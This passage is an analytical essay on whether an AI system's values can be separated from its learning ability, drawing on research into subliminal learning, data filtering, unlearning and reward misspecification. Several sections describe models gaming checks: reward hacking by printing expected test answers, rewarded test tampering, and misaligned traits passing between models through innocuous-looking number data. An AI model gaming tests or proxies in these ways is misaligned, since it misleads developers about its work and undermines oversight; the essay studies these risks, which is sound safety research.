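Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, offers a more optimistic account of human drives. On the podcast AXRP, Pope argued that the genome specifies a rough brain architecture, some reflexes and a set of simple reward circuits, for example for sugar. The brain learns to predict sensory input, and reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions came just before it. If a baby drinks juice and the sugar triggers a reward, the baby becomes more likely to reach for juice the next time it sees some. A "shard" is a tendency like this that becomes active in particular situations. Pope thinks adult values consist of a great many shards, including some that respond to a person's own thoughts. Reward shapes these values, but the person doesn't usually aim at reward itself.

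If this is right, human values require reward circuits but not machinery as elaborate as Yudkowsky supposed, since evolution didn't have to specify each response. *Shard Theory*, an introduction to the theory, considers how a person's values would change as their observations and hardwired reinforcement vary, so it treats both as causes. Pope told AXRP that he is not defending a blank-slate view and would initially expect genes and environment to influence a trait about equally. Twin and adoption studies try to measure this division.

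Pope's evidence that values are robust also poses a problem for separability. He points out that blind people have much the same morality as sighted people, despite receiving very different sensory data and although evolution probably didn't prepare the brain for blindness. Blindness changes the content of someone's experience but leaves most of the reward circuits alone. If values stay the same, this suggests either that blind people learn them from other experiences or that values depend heavily on the learner. Pope's evidence gives no reason to think that people could control a child's values by choosing what the child sees.

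In another of Pope's examples, an innate mechanism overrides an animal's entire history of reward. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected a compound that made the rats' bodies react as if they were dangerously short of salt. The rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, although it had never given them anything pleasant. According to Pope, the rats had learned from experience where salt was, and a built-in circuit made this knowledge attractive when their bodies needed salt.

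Pope draws hope from shard theory because developers can choose an AI system's reward function, whereas parents must accept the one their child is born with. That is a good reason to think people could shape an AI's values, but it relies on designing the learner as well as selecting its data.

### Learning from human text

Language models are the strongest case for premise 2. They have no appetite for sugar or company, and in pretraining they only learn to predict text. But people with human drives wrote that text, so it contains the behaviour those drives produced. A model can learn to write a kind reply without having whatever makes people want to be kind. An untrained language model also has no fixed goal for the text to overcome, unlike Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, which had one before its upbringing began.

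The experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this reply. Training on text about well-behaved AI systems made their model choose misaligned actions much less often, although nobody had given it human social drives. A model can therefore learn at least some lessons about how to behave without such drives. Pope described another text-based method on AXRP, in which developers label passages during pretraining according to how good the behaviour in them is. When they later give the model the label for good behaviour, it tends to produce text that matches the label.

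In these models, the training objective serves some of the same functions as a child's innate drives. Pretraining makes the model more likely to produce each word that people wrote, which amounts to a built-in tendency to imitate. If engineers reversed the objective, the same text would teach the model to avoid writing as people do. Premise 2 is therefore plausible if it means that a system can learn a lesson without human drives, but not if it means that the system's objective makes no difference.

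Imitation is also only the first stage of training for most leading models, and reinforcement learning follows it. Rewarding a model for tampering with tests during that second stage can strengthen the habit, even if every book in the pretraining data condemned cheating.

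## Learning ability that is itself learned from data

Premise 3 of the argument for separability is that the ability to learn carries no content of its own. This is nearly true of an untrained neural network, whose weights are random numbers. But such a network needs a vast number of examples to learn anything useful, whereas a trained language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The model gets this faster way of learning from its training data.

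### Learning from a prompt

Suppose a user types "sefa 4, bruk 9, sefa 4, bruk" and the model continues with "9". It has learned which number goes with "bruk" without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to in-weights learning, in which training gradually stores information in the weights.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) investigated where in-context learning comes from by training transformers on sequences of handwritten characters from various alphabets. The work is old and its networks were small, but the design is unusually clear. Each sequence showed eight characters with numerical labels, then a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character appeared three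 times among the first eight, so the network could either copy its label from the sequence or recall it from its weights. The other sequences contained characters picked at random, so copying rarely worked.

The researchers then tested the networks on unfamiliar characters, which they labelled 0 or 1 at random in each new sequence. A network could beat 50 percent only by using the labels in the sequence. The more bursty sequences a network had trained on, the better it did on this test and the worse it was at recalling labels from its weights. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Most networks were good at only one kind of learning, but some were good at both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies roughly like those of words in natural languages.

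Ordinary text is bursty too. An unusual surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages. Later research has examined how in-context learning depends on the variety of tasks in pretraining, and why it sometimes fades as training continues. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites much of this research.

But the data weren't enough by themselves. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks with the same number of layers and weights on the same sequences, and these never did better than chance on the unfamiliar characters. Bursty data therefore produced in-context learning in only one of the two kinds of network. Since in-context learning is a competence, this is evidence against both the knowledge thesis and premise 3.

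### How old content becomes part of the learner

Chan and colleagues also repeated the test with relabelled familiar characters and got similar results. Suppose a character had the label 7 throughout training, and a prompt now labels it 0. A transformer trained mostly on bursty sequences will tend to answer 0, while one trained on few of them will not. The two networks have the same architecture and receive the same prompt, but their training data gave them different inductive biases.

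The same applies to fine-tuning, because what the model learned in pretraining is by then part of the system that learns. Drexler wanted to delete a program's vocabulary and keep its routine for finding grammatical patterns, but a language model learns both from the same text.

A defender of separability can accept all this and reply that developers should vet the pretraining data too. If data create the ability to learn, then whoever controls all the data from the beginning also controls the resulting learner. This reply would work if two networks with identical pretraining always responded the same way to later data.

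### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's traits from data that have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a model to love cats. This model is the teacher.
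2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as three-digit numbers to continue the sequence 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on these numbers, without the instruction about cats. Then they ask for its favourite animal.

The student often answers that it likes cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in models whose weights are public. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports that the traits students acquired this way included misaligned behaviour. A careful reader of this training data would see only numbers, whereas in emergent misalignment they could at least see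 that the training code was insecure.

Nief and colleagues measured how often a student named the teacher's favourite animal. For wolves, the rate in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent in the best setting they tried with the default system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model it is Qwen. When they fine-tuned and tested the student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the rate reached 97.9 percent. The same student named wolves only 0.9 percent of the time when tested with the Qwen prompt, so a test that used only that prompt would have missed the preference.

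### Why the starting weights matter

A small example shows how training on numbers can transfer a preference from one model to another. Suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights, all starting at 0. The numbers each model writes depend on the sum of its weights, while its preference for owls depends only on the second weight. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its second weight to 0.2, which also shifts its numbers by 0.2. The student trains only to match those numbers. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally, to 0.1, so it acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls.

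Now suppose a different student model learns from the same numbers, and its output depends on the first weight minus the second. To match the shift of 0.2, gradient descent raises the first weight to 0.1 and lowers the second to −0.1. These changes weaken the student's preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result about teachers and students that start from the same weights. As Kitkana and Arora describe it, the theorem requires the student to start sufficiently close to the teacher, and it covers a single step of gradient descent. A version with squared errors is easy to derive. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J record how much each output changes with each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, and one training step of size η moves the student's weights by:

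`η Jᵀ J Δ`

The overlap between this movement and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change did not affect the outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small step, moving in the same direction strengthens the trait in the student too. The derivation does not require the outputs to be about the trait.

Real training takes many steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kitkana and Arora tested this case with a small network that had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs that meant nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy its three spare outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55 percent of real digits on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When the researchers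 removed the part of each update that happened to help with digits, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. The student had learned to recognise digits from data that contained none, which makes the knowledge thesis hard to defend for anyone who vets data by looking at them.

Starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee transfer, though. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teacher networks to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained student networks with the same starting weights to match the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. Convolutional students picked up essentially none of the confusion. Simpler, fully connected students showed it 41 percent as often as their teachers, and quantum neural networks 95 percent as often.

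### The same numbers in different learners

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common. Their models were versions of Pythia, a small language model with 160 million weights, and differed in their random starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

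| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect of the training content depends on the learner. Replacing neutral numbers with the teacher's numbers changes one learner a great deal and another very little. Both learners can receive exactly the same file, so the difference can't come from the content.

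The third row also shows that a defender could not have predicted which model the later numbers would affect, even by vetting every word of the pretraining text. Those models had read the same text in the same order and differed only in their random initialisation, yet a preference rarely passed from one to the other, and the effect was small when it did.

Transfer between different models is weak, but it does occur. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) summarises the original finding as no transfer between different base models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary. But Tang and colleagues found transfer well above chance in every condition, including between models with different architectures. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports transfer across models, though it is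 substantially weaker than transfer within one model.

Whether a trait transfers also depends on the kind of data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary prose can carry a trait between architectures, and suggests that the use of number sequences is one reason the early attempts mostly failed. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, students that were the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, so the training signal was more closely related to the trait.

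In another experiment directly relevant to premise 3, they saved copies of a model at different stages of pretraining and used them as teachers and students. When the teacher was a fixed late copy, students with more pretraining generally acquired a stronger preference from its numbers. The architecture and the numbers were the same, so the students' sensitivity to those numbers must have developed during pretraining. A simple formula explained about 95 to 98 percent of the variation in the Pythia models. It multiplies a factor for the teacher by a factor for the student and corrects for how close together their stages of pretraining were.

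Researchers disagree about the mechanism. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing the teacher model to love an animal adds a roughly constant shift to its internal activity, and that the student model learns a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. In their account, the trait doesn't pass between different models because each represents it differently.

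Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, produced it in a small model while training all the weights. The dispute affects how worried developers should be in practice, but it doesn't answer the objection to separability, because the fine-tuning method is part of the learner.

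Better vetting might catch some cases. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences by drawing each number independently, matching only how often the teacher used that number at the start of its answers. These sequences preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, so an auditor could have found a clue by counting how often each number appeared. In OLMo, another family of models, they preserved only 5 to 36 percent. An auditor who noticed that a dataset contained the number 412 unusually often would also have to test the particular model to learn how that affects it.

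### Removing memorised facts

If content has become part of the learner, developers may be able to remove it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memory from reasoning inside a model's weights. Their method relies on how sharply the model's average error rises when its weights move in a given direction. The error rises sharply if many texts depend on that direction, but hardly changes if only a few memorised texts do. The researchers removed directions of the second kind from three layers of an OLMo model with 7 billion weights.

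The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could complete word for word from 99.9 percent to 3.4 percent. It also weakened other abilities, to very different degrees.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
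| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The model kept its logical ability remarkably well, which is the best evidence here that memory and reasoning can be separated. But it lost more of its arithmetic than of its factual recall, so the division isn't between knowledge and ability. Drexler, by contrast, expected a distilled learner to keep mathematics and lose facts about the world. In one word problem about sheep, the model wrote out the same steps as before, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums, or that exact calculation may depend on directions that few other tasks use.

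The edit also left most facts in place. The model's accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, stayed about the same, while its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent. The edit would not be enough for someone who needed to be sure that all knowledge of a subject had been removed from the model.

### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, proposed going further in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He would remove some of a model's knowledge and keep what he calls its cognitive core. In the passage reproduced in Global Advisors' *Quote*, this core contains the algorithms and strategies for solving problems. In a post quoted in *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, he describes a model with a few billion weights that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for capability.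 Such a model would resemble Drexler's distilled learner, though Karpathy's post presents the effort as a race for capability.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke sees a practical case for such a model. It could run on a phone almost for free, and a short summary from a search engine would supply missing facts using far fewer resources than storing them in the weights would take. The main objection he considers is that reasoning may need a lot of background knowledge.

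Research from 2026 partly supports both sides. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact model trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, compared with the trillions large models usually get. Sources meant to teach facts made up only a fraction of its data. The model did well on two tests of mathematical reasoning and had some success on a broad test of knowledge. This suggests mathematical reasoning doesn't require encyclopedic knowledge, even if arithmetic and factual recall depend on similar directions in OLMo's weights. But the training data consisted largely of tasks, so practice on similar problems may explain part of the result, and *HRM-Text* claims only a partial separation.

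*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that small reasoning models often expressed uncertainty. Further reasoning helped when they had made a mistake on a problem they could solve, but it helped little when they lacked a necessary fact, which happened more often than with larger models. The proposed remedy, FLYBY, trains the small model to reason first and then request missing information from an external model. People could log or restrict those requests, much as Drexler wanted to meter a specialist's knowledge. However, the small models also benefited less from assistance, so access to facts may not fully replace having learned them.

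Recall and reasoning also help each other. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often reached an answer by first recalling related facts. Giving the model those facts with its reasoning switched off still helped considerably. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes how some developers try to keep the two apart by training models to mark each step as memory or reasoning. But the steps a model writes down don't always match the process that produced its answer, so these labels are weak evidence that memory and reasoning are separate in the model's weights.

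These projects measure what a model knows and can do, so they provide little evidence about whether a core without facts would also be free of unwanted tendencies. Merullo and colleagues' method might even preserve such tendencies, because it keeps the directions that many texts share, and a habit of flattering the user could affect answers on almost any subject. Nobody has tested this on their edited model, but a developer could plausibly remove the names of most chief executives from a model without reducing its flattery.

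## What a capable learner infers from incomplete data

Premise 4 of the argument for separability, that a model won't learn what the trainer leaves out, can fail when the model can infer the missing information from the remaining data. Suppose a trainer tries to hide from a model that Maria is Tom's aunt by deleting every sentence that states it. If other documents contain the facts that Maria is Ana's sister and Ana is Tom's mother, the model can still work it out. But if the trainer wants to hide the four-digit code of Maria's bicycle lock, deleting the code is enough unless it can be inferred from something else in the documents, such as her birthday.

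A dataset can contain a fact, imply it, or leave it undetermined. When Drexler proposed limiting what a system knows, he relied on facts that the data leave undetermined. Vocabulary was his clearest example, because a system can't infer a language's words from sources unrelated to that language. For most other missing facts, it is harder to tell in advance whether the rest of the data imply them.

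### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can work out a fact that none of its training documents state. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and hidden places with labels such as "City 50337". The hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place, and added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

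A single distance from a known place narrows a city's location to a circle on the globe. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third can settle which point is right. Someone who vetted the documents one at a time would find no sentence identifying City 50337. Yet when asked which city it was, with no distances in the prompt, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56 percent of the time.

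The other four tasks also hid something that the model could learn only by combining many examples.

| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it is | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but answers from 22 of 24 models showed whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8 |
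| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions | Each function's formula | Most of the simple formulas right, more complex ones often wrong |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unlabelled functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the correct value |

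GPT-4 inferred more of what lay behind the training data than GPT-3.5 did on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models (they left out the functions task because of its cost). On three of them, GPT-4 was no better at predicting new examples of the kind it had trained on, so a developer who measured only performance on the training task would have missed the difference. The researchers warn that the two models may also differ in architecture and fine-tuning method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

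They thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in this way, because real cases would require much more complicated reasoning from much messier data. Both models are now far behind the best systems, so their successes are better evidence about current models than their failures are.

Later research has examined what else models can infer from their training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained on examples of consistently choosing the riskier of two options and could then report that they were risk-takers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses evidence that models absorb more from a source when other training examples agree with it. The effect of one document therefore depends partly on the others, which is another reason vetting documents separately may not be enough.

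### What different readers find in the same data

In Claude Shannon's information theory, the amount of information in a message doesn't depend on the reader's computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in an enemy's code. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing.

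Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to V, the set of prediction models that a particular reader is able to use:

`usable information from X about Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)`

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any model in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability the model gave the actual outcome, so it is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 0 bits for a probability of 1.

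Suppose a log records two lamps, each on or off at random, and a door that opens only when exactly one lamp is on. Reader A can use only models that look at one lamp. The door is open half the time whether the left lamp is on or off, and the same is true for the right lamp. Reader A's surprise is therefore 1 bit with or without the lamps, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. Reader B can compare the lamps and predict the door perfectly, so for B the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If A vetted the log before B trained on it, A would report that the lamps don't help predict the door.

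Giving a reader more models never makes its best possible prediction worse, because it can still use the old ones. The usable information X provides about Y can still fall, though, if the reader can now predict Y without X. Training also doesn't always find the best available model, so *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) says that usable information depends on a learner's inductive biases as well as on how many patterns it can express.

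Drexler claims that information absent from a system's inputs will also be absent from its outputs. This is true of information in Shannon's sense, but trainers can remove only what they or their filters detect, and a more capable learner may detect information they missed.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, distinguish between the patterns that a reader can learn and what looks like noise to that reader. Among programs that run within a time limit, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of a dataset, counting the program's own length and the extra bits needed to fill in whatever it fails to predict. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, and the number of extra bits is the data's time-bounded entropy.

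The researchers tested the idea with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule, applied 48 times, updated each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With one rule, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With another, they made no progress, and with a third, they kept improving as they used more computing power. All three rules are equally short, and anyone who knows the rule and has time to apply it 48 times can work out the last row exactly.

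Finzi and colleagues also trained models on records of chess games. Some records listed the moves and then the final position, while others gave the final position first. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and models trained on the second format learned more structure from the same games. With little computing power, the difference disappeared. The effect of reordering the data therefore depended on the learner's capacity, so this is another case in which data and learner interact.

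Epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts. It usually increases with computing power, though Finzi and colleagues give an exception. They also stress that it doesn't show what the structure is good for. A developer could not tell from a high value that a dataset implies something dangerous.

### Removing a topic from pretraining

The researchers in the city experiment planted its clues on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well omission works on ordinary text. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights after removing documents on biological topics open to misuse. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a later stage.

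Measuring the result was difficult because a model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer on the standard test would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance level. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not decline.

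The ignorance was also hard to reverse. The filtered models resisted relearning the removed topic through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

But when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. This is a serious gap for any system that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could look the facts up themselves. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal activity on the chosen topic, did stop models from using the passage. None of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

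O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about the removed topic, expecting them to reduce the models' knowledge of it. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Someone checking the documents would have seen only wrong answers and might reasonably have expected them not to improve the scores.

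Deleting whole documents is a crude way to filter training data, because a harmless document can contain a few revealing words. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English documents containing occasional French phrases. The example shows how easily a trainer can be wrong about what has been left out. It doesn't contradict Drexler's point about vocabulary, since the training data included French words.

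Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared deleting documents from the training data with deleting individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Deleting tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than deleting documents did for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest models trained with token deletion scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

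They measured the effect by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models, deleting tokens made training on medicine over 7,000 times less efficient, so 7,000 hours of filtered training left a model about as good at predicting medical text as one hour of unfiltered training on the same hardware. Deleting documents made training around 30 times less efficient.

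Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that filtering works even better if developers also change the training procedure. While pretraining a model with 1 billion weights on filtered text, they mixed in steps that suppressed medical knowledge. To predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, this model needed over 20 times as much further training on medical text as one that had only had its data filtered. This helps anyone who wants to keep a model ignorant, but it works by changing how quickly the model learns from the same text.

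### Which omissions last

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. The figure of 7,000 compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so it can rise even while larger filtered models get better at medicine, as long as unfiltered models improve faster. The trend therefore doesn't show that premise 4 gets safer with capacity. Rathi and Radford interpret it in much this way, as slower improvement on medical text. It is good evidence that omitting data holds a model back, but their largest model was small by current standards, and the trend doesn't show that a much larger one would still lack medical knowledge.

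Omitting a fact from the training data is least reliable when related facts remain. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by deleting Persian sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital. The model still predicted many such facts in Persian, including some that it got wrong in English and so probably hadn't carried over from there. Deleting every sentence that mentioned the fact's subject, such as the country, worked better but removed 8.5 percent of the Persian tokens. A control that removed almost as much text at random left the evidence for the facts in place, so the researchers attribute the improvement to the missing evidence rather than the smaller amount of text.

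Developers who try to delete facts from a finished model have the same problem. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that a fact can disappear from a model's direct answers and still follow from other facts the model retains, like Maria's relationship to Tom. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes finding the smallest set of related facts whose removal would block every verified way of inferring the target fact. In Maria's case, removing either of the other two family relationships would be enough. The method has to examine each model separately because models know different related facts, so deletions that work for one may be insufficient for another. A more capable model might also infer the fact in a way that nobody had checked.

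Omission is much more secure for arbitrary facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout pretraining. Software makes the same replacements in users' questions and puts the names back in the answers. GPT-3.5 identified Paris from such a placeholder in the city experiment, but it had already been trained on text that used the name. A model trained without the name could at best infer where the city was and what people ate there. Greater capacity would not let it infer that the city is called "Paris", although a single unfiltered prompt could reveal the name.

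In practice, a learner may also fail to find some facts that the data imply. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom number generator looks almost completely random to any reader with realistic limits on computing time, even though a short program and a short secret key produce all of it. The proof assumes the generator is secure, as most of modern cryptography does. Few of the facts developers want to remove have this protection. Descriptions of laboratory methods, for example, are written to help people understand the methods.

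Filtering may also become less attractive as developers gain computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text, and suggests that those helpful in small training runs may eventually give worse results than no filter. The paper did not study filters for hazardous topics, so its results don't show that those filters stop working. But if large models can benefit from almost any text, developers will have more reason to keep text that a cautious filter would remove.

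### Facts and dispositions

A developer can aim for a model that lacks a particular fact, but a model can't lack a disposition in the same way. If the developer removes every scan that shows how radiologists handle doubtful shadows, the radiology model will still either flag a doubtful shadow or not, depending on the remaining data and the model's inductive bias.

O'Brien and colleagues also contrast their own success with two studies that filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the models in those studies were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents. Under this hypothesis, a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic or to try to help with a harmful request, and it may need some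 acquaintance with bad behaviour to resist it.

Researchers disagree about whether a model needs to know a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that it does, and puts a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during training instead of deleting them. In its experiments, models that retained more of the hazardous subject refused more precisely. But Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. The two results may be compatible. A model can refuse a whole unfamiliar subject if it can recognise it, but to refuse only the dangerous part, it must also be able to tell that part from the rest.

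Purely factual text can also change how a model behaves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it act in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In older work, models were trained on text saying that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and they then answered in German when addressed as Pangolin. Neither the bird names nor the description of Pangolin contains any bad behaviour for a filter to remove.

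Filtering can still change how a model tends to behave. Tice and colleagues removed most of the text about AI from pretraining, and their model chose fewer misaligned actions, but adding documents about well-behaved AI worked much better. The added documents gave the model a different way to behave, while filtering only removed examples, so the model's behaviour depended on whatever else it had learned.

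## What changes when only capacity changes

Premise 5 of the argument for separability is that a system with more learning capacity learns the same lesson better. Taken literally, this conflicts with neutrality, the claim that capacity makes behaviour neither safer nor less safe. Learning a sound lesson better should make the system safer, but if the lesson contains a mistake, learning it better could make the system worse, and premise 5 would still be true. Separability requires content that is safe for a weak learner to stay safe for a strong one.

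Researchers test the effect of capacity by varying a learner's size, training time or skill while keeping its data or reward function the same. Size is the easiest to vary, but it is only a rough measure of capacity, since a well-trained small model can outperform a badly trained large one.

### Why a flawed objective makes capacity matter

Developers often can't measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies it. Suppose developers want a program that works for users, and they give a code-writing model one point for each of ten tests its program passes. The model can take four approaches, each requiring more skill than the last.

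| Approach | Skill needed | Tests passed | Works for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a rough program | 1 | 4 | 40% of the time |
| Write a careful program | 2 | 8 | 80% of the time |
| Recognise the ten test inputs and print the expected answers | 3 | 10 | 5% of the time |
| Write a fully correct program | 4 | 10 | 100% of the time |

Assume that training leads each learner to the highest-scoring approach it can find. From skill 1 to skill 2, the score and the program's usefulness both double, so the score looks like an excellent proxy for usefulness. At skill 3 the score rises again, to 10, but the program works only 5 percent of the time. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The learners at skills 1 and 2 behaved well only because they couldn't find this approach.

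At skill 4, the trick and the correct program both score 10, so the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns, and more capacity may undo the damage. But suppose one of the ten tests has a wrong expected answer. The correct program then passes only nine tests while the trick still passes ten, and extra skill cannot raise the correct program's score.

### Nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The experiment is old and its agents were tiny by current standards, but the researchers deliberately varied the agents' capacity. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward, then measured how well they did on a separate "true" reward. The agents controlled cars in a traffic simulation, set restrictions in a simulated pandemic, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic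 patient, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

Across these four settings, the researchers wrote nine proxies, each with one of three kinds of flaw. Some included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One measured the right thing over too small an area, monitoring speed only near a junction.

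Pan and colleagues increased the number of weights in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the decline was sudden, because above a certain size the agents switched to a different strategy.

One of the sudden declines happened in a task where cars join a motorway. The proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the true reward depended on commuting time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large networks learned to stop on the slip road and stay there, which can keep the average speed higher. Suppose 19 cars are travelling at 60 miles an hour and one is waiting to join. If everyone slows to 50 to let it in, the average speed is 50. If it never joins, the average is 19 × 60 / 20 = 57, but the waiting car's commuting time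 keeps growing.

Some of the other declines are less clearly failures. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy covered public health and the economy but not political popularity. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as worse only because early restrictions are unpopular. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the patient's expected costs. Many patients would choose the larger network's treatment. The traffic results are therefore better evidence of harm than the total count of five declines.

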